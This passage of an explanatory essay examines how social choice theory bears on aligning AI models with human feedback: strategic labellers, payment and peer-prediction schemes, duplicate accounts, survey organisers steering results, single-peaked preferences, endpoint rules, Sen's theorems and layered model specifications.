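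The median and mean of labellers' weights must also have the same sign. The proof assumes that the weights are independent draws from a distribution with few extreme values, but this doesn't guarantee matching signs when opinion is lopsided. If 60% of labellers have a weight of −1 and 40% have a weight of 3, the mean is 0.6 but the median is −1, so adding labellers and data makes the method more likely to settle on the wrong sign. With perfect information, the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature, which ignores how much people care.

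### Exact protection by voting or by lot

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set estimation aside and look for exactly strategyproof rules. They assume that the model will face a known mix of questions with two possible answers each, and that people's rewards are again weighted sums of features. A separate vote on each question is then strategyproof, as long as extra support never hurts an answer. So is a random dictatorship, which draws a labeller for each question and answers as that person would. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because people's preferences are restricted to ones that add up across questions. The developer doesn't need a separate model for each labeller, since one model with suitably random answers can give everyone the same expected welfare as separate models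 would, or come as close as one likes.

The worst-case loss of a random dictatorship has no limit. If 99 people slightly prefer one answer and one person badly needs the other, the model gives the majority's answer 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the rule on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers. The rule lost only a limited part of the best achievable welfare, because these groups didn't have a majority with weak preferences opposing a minority with very strong ones. Some of the 2,387 people who had judged language model answers still did worse than they would have under a model that chose answers at random.

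Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary RLHF becomes strategyproof if labellers make no random errors and the training questions match those the model will face. This is compatible with the earlier results because it concerns a model that uses the fitted probabilities as they are. Such a model gives more popular answers more often, but not always, so a false vote only makes the answer the voter prefers less likely. Developers usually then train the model towards the highest-scoring answers, which can bring back the incentive to misreport. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that labellers can have reason to misreport under the Borda-like rule in reward fitting, and concludes that developers should treat data collection as a problem of designing incentives.

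### Payments and earned influence

Payments can make honest reporting worthwhile where a voting rule can't. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share the cost of a single model. Each group reports how much it values different answers, and the provider maximises the total reported value, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Without payments, a group that places some value on every answer but prefers some to others can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite.

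Their remedy extends a standard scheme from auction theory, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, which charges each group for the loss that its report causes the others. In a simple case, two hospitals choose between two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value to hospital 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Value to hospital 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 6 |

The provider trains model A. Hospital 1 pays 3, because hospital 2 gets a model worth 1 to it instead of one worth 4. If hospital 2 claims that model B is worth 10, it gets model B but has to pay the 4 that hospital 1 loses. It then gains nothing overall, whereas honesty would have left it with 1. Groups can't gain by overstating their size either. The provider doesn't need to know anyone's true values, but it must be able to identify the groups and collect money from them, and each group's values must be expressible in money. Such payments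 may suit hospitals, but they would be a strange way to find out whether the public thinks candour is wiser than comfort.

Other schemes pay labellers by comparing their answers with those of their peers. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes one that uses three replies, A, B and C. You compare A with B, a second labeller compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. If you say that A beats B, you get a bonus of 2 if the second labeller says that C beats B, and a penalty of 2 if the third says that C beats A. If you say that B beats A, the bonus and the penalty are swapped. The reasoning is that if A really is better than B, C should beat B more often than it beats A.

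The scheme works without anyone knowing the right answer, but it assumes that all labellers make noisy judgments of one shared ordering and want to maximise their pay. A labeller then does best by answering honestly if the others do, though labellers would earn just as much if everyone reversed their answers. Chen and colleagues found that the scheme also favoured honesty on real data about sushi and music, which didn't fit the assumptions perfectly. It can fail badly when values conflict. In a large population divided like the nine people in the running example, three people in nine rank C above B and five in nine rank C above A. A labeller who says that A beats B then loses 4/9 of a point on average, and one who says the opposite gains 4/9, although seven people in nine believe that A is better.

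Such schemes usually also assume that a labeller's satisfaction rises in proportion to the payment. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and presents a scheme for yes-or-no reports that favours honesty for anyone who prefers a higher score. A labeller who cares more about the model than about the money can still accept lower pay to steer it.

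A platform can also give more influence to workers whose feedback proves accurate. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, start with equal weights for all workers and adjust them as the platform learns who was right. They prove that workers who want lasting influence do best by being honest. The average shortfall against the most accurate worker also disappears over time, which it doesn't under the median. But the platform has to find out the truth eventually, for example from road sensors that detect traffic jams, and it has no comparable way to check a value judgement, such as whether candour is wiser than comfort.

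Much of the work on paying labellers concerns carelessness rather than strategy. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that unmonitored labellers save effort by answering at random, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes test questions for assessing labellers and setting their pay. A strategic labeller who recognises the test questions can answer them properly and lie on the rest. *Users as Annotators* (2025) deals with anonymous users, for whom contracts and test questions aren't feasible. Its method shows users answers from two models, one known to be better, and infers their reliability from their choices, so someone who sincerely prefers the other model's values would look unreliable.

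### Duplicate accounts and organised groups

The median limits the influence of each account, which helps only if each account belongs to a different person. In the example about prognoses, a labeller who opposes detail can turn the median negative by adding six accounts that agree with them. *Anduin* (2026) describes the same problem in online markets. If a ranking counts how many different buyers a seller has had, the seller can raise its rank by making small payments to itself from fake buyer accounts.

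The developer therefore needs some evidence of identity. *Solidago* (2022) describes a system that combines people's comparisons on the platform Tournesol and uses validated email addresses as this evidence. The system gives some trust in advance to an address at the World Health Organization, because few people can create several, but none to an address from a free provider. This keeps out easily created duplicate accounts but favours people who belong to recognised institutions. People can also make comparisons privately, which protects someone who criticises an employer but prevents outsiders from checking the data for attacks.

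Organised groups of real people are harder to stop. A classical result that Hao and Duan cite says that even a group can't manipulate the median of a single quantity to the benefit of all its members, if each person wants the result as close as possible to their own ideal. With two features, people can trade votes:

| | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labeller 1 | 5 | −1 |
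| Labeller 2 | −1 | 5 |
| Labeller 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Median | −1 | −1 |

Suppose each feature can range from −1 to 1. If everyone is honest, the model sets both features to −1, which gives labellers 1 and 2 a reward of −4 each and labeller 3 a reward of 2. Labellers 1 and 2 can agree to support each other's favourite feature. Both medians then become positive, and the model sets both features to 1. This raises the rewards of labellers 1 and 2 to 4 each and lowers labeller 3's to −2. The total rises from −6 to 6, so coordination can sometimes make up for the fact that the median ignores how strong preferences are. With other numbers, the same kind of trade could lower the total, and a developer who sees only the reports can't tell which has happened.

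Protecting training against strategic labellers doesn't protect the labellers against whoever organises the survey. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows that an organiser can steer a model by choosing who judges what, even if everyone answers honestly and does the same amount of work as before. If Alice often judges health answers unsafe and Bob often judges political answers unsafe, assigning health to Alice and politics to Bob produces more "unsafe" verdicts than the reverse. Liu and colleagues simulated this with recorded judgments of chatbot safety, using people's past judgments to decide the assignments. In one test, the resulting model flagged 72% of new items as unsafe, compared with 16% when the assignments ignored past judgments. In three other tests the increase was only five to nine percentage points, and one of these increases could have been due to chance.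 In a separate task about hazards in videos, fixing some assignments in advance by a rule that ignored judgments reduced the organiser's power but didn't remove it.

### Do real labellers misreport strategically?

There is little direct evidence that labellers or members of the public misreport to change how a model behaves. Hao and Duan cite studies in which many Amazon Mechanical Turk workers gave false answers to screening questions, for instance about their experience or devices, to get better-paid tasks. They also mention weather forecasters who exaggerate the chance of rain, which they interpret as a bid for influence. These cases show that people misreport when it benefits them, but none involves steering a model. Experiments by Sun and colleagues with real language models confirm that people could gain by misreporting, but don't show that anyone does.

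Paid labellers may have more reason to please the developer than to promote their own values. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI chose labellers for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. The researchers compared candidates' rankings with their own and tended to reject people who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A candidate who wanted the job had reason to guess the researchers' rankings, which would hide disagreement instead of exaggerating it.

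Unstable answers are better documented than strategic ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets and found that labellers' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This instability makes strategic behaviour hard to detect, because a lie, a minority view and an opinion made up on the spot can all produce the same unusual answer. An experiment could separate them by telling only some labellers that their comparisons will shape a model they will later have to use, then checking whether those labellers make more extreme choices than the rest.

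## Do shared structure, richer information or several targets remove the problem?

So far, the developer has had to combine whatever comparisons people submit into one target. The developer can also change this task in three ways, by relying on a pattern in people's disagreements, asking how strongly people hold their views, or training models to follow more than one target.

### Disagreement along a single line

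People can disagree about which value is wisest and still agree on how the values are arranged along a line. Suppose candour (A), autonomy (C) and comfort (B) differ mainly in how much bad news the model volunteers: all of it, only what the patient asks about, or as little as possible. Someone who puts candour first would then put comfort last, because it lies at the other end of the line. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed on one line so that everyone likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction.

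The nine people's rankings don't fit any such line. With three values, a single-peaked ranking never puts the middle one last, but here each value is someone's last choice. The rankings would fit if the four people who put candour first moved comfort to last place:

| Number of people | Ranking, wisest first | C over A | A over B | C over B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A, C, B | No | Yes | Yes |
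| 3 | C, A, B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | B, C, A | Yes | No | No |
| Supporters | | 5 | 7 | 7 |

The majorities now form the ranking autonomy over candour over comfort. The economist Duncan Black studied this condition in 1948. To see why it prevents cycles, suppose majorities put x over y, y over z and z over x, where z is the value in the middle of the line. The first two majorities share at least one member, who ranks x over y over z. That person puts the middle value last, which the condition rules out. The winning value is the median person's favourite. If the nine people line up by their favourites, with four at candour, three at autonomy and two at comfort, the fifth person stands at autonomy.

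List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, found a similar condition for yes-or-no judgments. His condition, unidimensional alignment, puts the people in a line instead of the options. It holds if, for every proposition, all the people who accept it stand on one side of all those who reject it. Suppose five people agree that an assistant should refuse to write a fasting plan exactly when fasting is dangerous and the assistant should protect adults from such dangers. Here they stand in order from the least to the most cautious:

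| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fasting is dangerous | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protect adults from such dangers | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refuse | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgments are the same as person 3's. If a majority accepts a proposition, its supporters form an unbroken run from one end of the line, and a run of three or more people out of five must include person 3, who is in the middle. The same is true when a majority rejects a proposition. Since person 3's judgments are consistent, the majority's are too.

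The three people who judged the original fasting request can't form such a line, because each disagrees with the other two about one proposition. Whoever stood in the middle would disagree with the people on both sides about that proposition.

With an even number of people, the group accepts whatever the middle two agree on, and leaves a proposition undecided only if the vote on it is tied. List proves that for aligned profiles, majority voting is the only rule that treats all people and all propositions alike and gives consistent, deductively closed judgments, with no gaps except ties. The developer doesn't need to know the order of people along the line, or even what the line represents. People can line up differently on different topics if the topics are logically separate.

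### Can discussion create a shared line?

List suggests that people can line up like this if they agree on the scale that divides them, such as how cautious to be, and if each proposition has a threshold on that scale where people switch from rejecting it to accepting it. This is less demanding than agreeing on the propositions themselves, and discussion might help people achieve it.

In 2013, List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean tested this idea for rankings, using data from Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of the public discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts. Participants' rankings were closer to single-peaked after the discussions, and the change was larger on less prominent issues. Agreement in general didn't increase, so the change wasn't just a side effect of people agreeing more. The result is encouraging for questions such as how an AI model should talk to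 patients, which most people have probably never considered.

A single exception to single-peakedness can be enough to create a cycle, though. Suppose four people rank A over B over C and four rank B over C over A. All eight rankings are single-peaked on a line with B in the middle. If a ninth person ranks C over A over B, then A beats B by 5 to 4, B beats C by 8 to 1, and C beats A by 5 to 4.

The organisers of a discussion can also influence which line people have in mind. Autonomy looks like the compromise if the briefing materials present the choice as how much bad news to volunteer, but it is at one end if they present it as how far the model should steer the conversation. Dozens of values, like the 85 in the moral graph trial, are also unlikely to fit on one line.

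### Judging what is acceptable

Sometimes a developer only needs to know which answers people find acceptable, not which they like best. Miller (2026), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, studies how to combine such judgments when the options lie on a line. Miller mainly applies the approach to legal standards, such as which statements count as defamatory, but suggests developers could also use it to judge whether a model's answers lean too far to the political left or right.

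Suppose three people report which answers they accept on a left-to-right scale. The first accepts everything between 1 and 6, the second everything between 2 and 3, and the third everything between 4 and 5. If the developer takes a majority vote on each answer, those between 2 and 3 and those between 4 and 5 pass, but those between 3 and 4 fail. The model could then lean slightly left or right but not take a position in between.

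Miller's endpoint rules avoid such gaps by setting the two limits separately. For n people, the group's lower limit is the p-th lowest of the individual lower limits, and its upper limit is the q-th highest of the individual upper limits, where p + q is at most n + 1. With three people and p = q = 2, these are the medians, so the group accepts everything between 2 and 5. That includes an answer at 3.5, even though only the first person accepts it. The second thinks it is too far right and the third thinks it is too far left, so neither objection has a majority.

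An endpoint rule can accept answers that nobody accepts. If one person accepts only answers between 1 and 2, another accepts only those between 3 and 4, and p = q = 1, the group also accepts 2.5. Choosing p and q so that they add up to n + 1 prevents this. For any answer the group accepts, at least p people have a lower limit at or below it and at least q have an upper limit at or above it, so at least one person is in both groups and accepts the answer. The two numbers needn't be equal. For example, on a scale of how much dangerous detail an answer contains, a developer with nine evaluators could set p to 2 and q to 8, so that the group's upper limit exceeds the personal upper limit of at most one evaluator.

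Miller proves that the endpoint rules are the only anonymous and strategyproof rules under which shifting everyone's limits by the same amount shifts the result by that amount. The proof assumes that people like a result less as its limits move away from their own. Averaging the limits isn't strategyproof, for the same reason that averaging estimates isn't.

This result requires people to agree on how the options are ordered along a line. Miller proved in 2013 that without such an order, comparable conditions let a community forbid an action only if every member finds it unacceptable. A large and diverse public would then forbid almost nothing. The problem also becomes much harder with two dimensions. For example, people might accept faster driving only from better-trained drivers, or a blunter prognosis only from a model that also offers more support.

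### Asking how strongly people feel

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings. The economist Amartya Sen, whose diagnosis the moral graph's designers cite, argued that this is too little information, because a ranking doesn't show whether someone slightly prefers candour or finds the alternatives intolerable. Suppose each of the nine people could score the values from 0 to 10, and a point meant the same for everyone. Here are two possible cases, which differ only in the scores of the four people who put candour first:

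| | Candour (A) | Comfort (B) | Autonomy (C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the 4, with strong views | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Each of the 4, with mild views | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Each of the 2 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Each of the 3 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Total if the 4 have strong views | 64 | 36 | 42 |
| Total if the 4 have mild views | 64 | 56 | 74 |

Candour has the highest total in the first case and autonomy in the second, although everyone's ranking is the same in both. Any rule that uses only rankings must therefore give the same result in both cases. Adding up scores always produces a group ranking, possibly with ties, and it respects unanimity and has no dictator. It also keeps a form of independence, because scores for comfort don't affect how the group ranks candour and autonomy.

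However, Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds if the scores aren't comparable between people. If we can't compare one person's points with another's, the group's verdict shouldn't change when we stretch or shift one person's scale. Under independence, the verdict on candour and autonomy depends only on each person's scores for those two values. Stretching and shifting the scale can turn any two different scores into any other two in the same order, so a person who gives 10 and 0 must count the same as one who gives 10 and 8. Only the order of each person's scores can then affect the verdict.

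Rough comparisons between people can be enough to settle a choice. In the first case, four people's scores favour candour over autonomy by a total of 40 points, and the other five's favour autonomy by 18. Candour stays ahead even if a point from the five is worth twice as much as a point from the four. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives the real example that one person's severe illness should count for more than another's inconvenience in wearing a mask. But the paper argues that every such comparison needs a moral justification, which utility theory can't provide by itself.

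Strength of feeling is hard to measure. If each person makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two answers can produce the same data as one evenly split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues describe several remedies. Under some assumptions about how preferences depend on the features of answers, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population. Asking people to pick the best of three answers or recording how long they take to choose can also help, but someone who takes a long time may be torn between the answers or may be reading carefully.

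It isn't even clear what a developer should measure when people compare values. A person who calls candour much wiser than comfort might mean that candour matters more to them, that they are very sure, or that the difference in wisdom is large. Adding up how much values matter to people resembles adding up their welfare, while adding up how sure they are is more like weighing evidence. These measures can differ, because a person can be very sure about a comparison that hardly matters to them.

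Scores also give people a new reason to misreport. In the first case, the three people who put autonomy first can give candour 0 instead of 8. Candour's total then falls to 40, and autonomy wins with 42. If everyone else then gives their favourite 10 and the other values 0, candour wins again, with 40 points to autonomy's 30 and comfort's 20. The developer now learns only people's first choices, as in a plurality vote. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that median ratings, like median estimates, resist exaggeration. But median ratings lose most of the information about strength of preference that the developer wanted.

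### Giving people different models

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that groups that disagree about AI could have separate systems. A developer could form the groups in advance, for example by country, or after looking at feedback. In the nine-person example, three models would be enough to match everyone's ranking.

Real groups are rarely unanimous, and the theorems apply again inside any group that disagrees about three or more values. The developer could go further and personalise the model for each user. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that treat each person's preferences as a mix of a few shared components, which a developer can estimate from a handful of comparisons. They also warn that a personalised model could reinforce what its user already believes.

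Separate models work best when the replies affect only the user. A landlord's assistant can follow the landlord's values when it suggests a holiday, but its letters to tenants affect people who didn't choose those values. Some institutions also need a single system. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of the US federal government, which may want one for all citizens. They also point out that separate AI systems with different goals might conflict.

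Even private choices can cause trouble, as Sen showed in another theorem from 1970. Suppose Ann and Ben each decide whether their own assistant speaks bluntly about their health. Ann dislikes bluntness, but would rather put up with it herself than have Ben exposed to it. Ben likes it, but thinks Ann needs it more than he does. They rank three of the possible outcomes as follows:

| Who gets blunt replies | Ann's ranking | Ben's ranking |
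| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | First | Third |
| Only Ann | Second | First |
| Only Ben | Third | Second |

If Ann and Ben each choose for themselves, only Ben gets blunt replies, but both would prefer that only Ann got them. Sen proved that no rule that handles every possible combination of preferences can let at least two people each decide a private matter and also never pick an outcome when everyone prefers another. The developer can avoid the conflict by ignoring what people want for each other's assistants. That seems right for a private setting, though it overrides a preference that Ann and Ben share.

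### One boundary with freedom inside it

OpenAI combines a shared target with individual choice through its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that in the October 2026 version, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both sets of limits. Each instruction has a level of authority, and the higher level prevails in a conflict. If a user asks for help making a bomb, for example, the model should give priority to the safety boundary (OpenAI, *our approach to the model spec*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that only the document itself can give instructions at the highest level, but users can explicitly override the principles at their own level.

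In social choice terms, each level works like a dictatorship over its own questions. Two patients who disagree about candour and comfort can each tell the model how to talk to them, so nobody has to combine their views. The remaining disagreements are about the boundary, which is the same for everyone, and the defaults, which many users may never change. OpenAI settles both by writing the document.

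The boundary doesn't settle every conflict between values either. The new version is built around five values that, as Mowshowitz observes, often conflict: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human values to use good judgment where their instructions run out. In those situations, training determines how the model weighs the five values, and it still needs a target.

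A developer could ask the public to help set the boundary, which would be easier than asking for a ranking of values. A group can vote on any number of unrelated questions, such as whether a model may ever hide a prognosis from a patient who asks for it, without contradicting itself. For limits on a scale, the developer could use an endpoint rule. Contradictions can still arise when the questions are connected, as in the fasting case. People can also disagree about where private choice should end, so the developer has to ask about that too.

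### Do the theorems rule out democratic alignment?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) concludes that RLHF has no unique voting rule for aligning models democratically, because of Arrow's theorem, and that it cannot align a model with everyone, because of Sen's theorem about private choices. Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build models for particular groups of users.

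Arrow's theorem is an odd basis for the first conclusion, because it shows that no rule meets a certain set of conditions, not that several rules are equally good. An example from Conitzer and colleagues supports the conclusion more directly. They consider 23 voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Borda's method picks C, with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs overrides the narrowest majority in the cycle and picks B. Although all three methods treat every voter equally, a developer can decide the outcome by choosing the method. That is a good reason to publish the choice, as Mishra proposes.

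Mishra uses "democratic norms" to mean treating every participant equally. A developer can do that despite Arrow's theorem by using Borda's or Kemeny's method. Both methods give up independence, so the theorem is an objection to them only if independence is also a democratic norm.

The second conclusion is less secure. Sen's theorem shows that private choices can conflict with a unanimous preference in some profiles, which isn't enough to support Mishra's claim that any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Mishra's own illustration doesn't contain the conflict. One labeller ranks three statements about a political party in the order 3, 1, 2, and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. Respecting their private choices puts statement 2 above 3 and 3 above 1. The labellers agree only that 3 is better than 1, which is consistent with this order. Ann and Ben's rankings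 do produce the conflict, but only because each cares about the other's assistant. A single model may well disappoint many users, but the more obvious reason is that it treats people with different values alike, which personal settings can partly correct.

Conitzer and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from Arrow's theorem, though they don't answer Mishra's argument directly. Since avoiding dictators, oligarchies and vetoes requires weakening independence, they want developers to choose deliberately among the rules that weaken it. In one of their proposals, several people rank the answers to each prompt, and the developer combines their rankings with an explicit rule before training the reward model. In another, the developer trains a model to predict how different people would rate an answer, then combines the predicted ratings of a representative sample of the public.

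These proposals would make explicit a choice that is implicit in ordinary RLHF, but the developer still has to make it. Social choice theory explains why the three methods disagree about the 23 voters, but not which option should win. The options are also hard to define, because people can compare a few answers but the developer has to choose a whole model. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that this has made the classical results difficult to apply. *Axiomatic Choice* (2025) objects that social choice theory uses too narrow a set of axioms to represent everything people want from AI systems, and proposes a more general framework.

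*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes the more basic objection that preferences are the wrong thing to combine. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. Their answers are evidence about enjoyment, but they don't settle whether such a model would be good overall. It might be right to give copyright holders a veto. The paper proposes that developers align each kind of system with norms the people affected could agree on. Self-driving cars, for example, should follow the rules of the road.

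People may well find it easier to agree on such norms than on a ranking of every outcome. Where they don't agree, the theorems about judgments apply to "the assistant should refuse" just as they do to "candour is wiser than comfort". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* replies that people can use separate systems when the effects on others are small, and that developers can rely on norms that people would hypothetically accept. The second reply gives considerable power to whoever works out what people would accept.

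The same paper distinguishes the procedure a developer uses from the standard for judging the result. A rule that violates independence can still produce a model that people have good reason to accept. Conversely, majority voting on a single yes-or-no question satisfies every applicable condition in Arrow's theorem. But if most labellers don't recognise a demeaning stereotype as harmful, the developer will still train the model to treat it as harmless.
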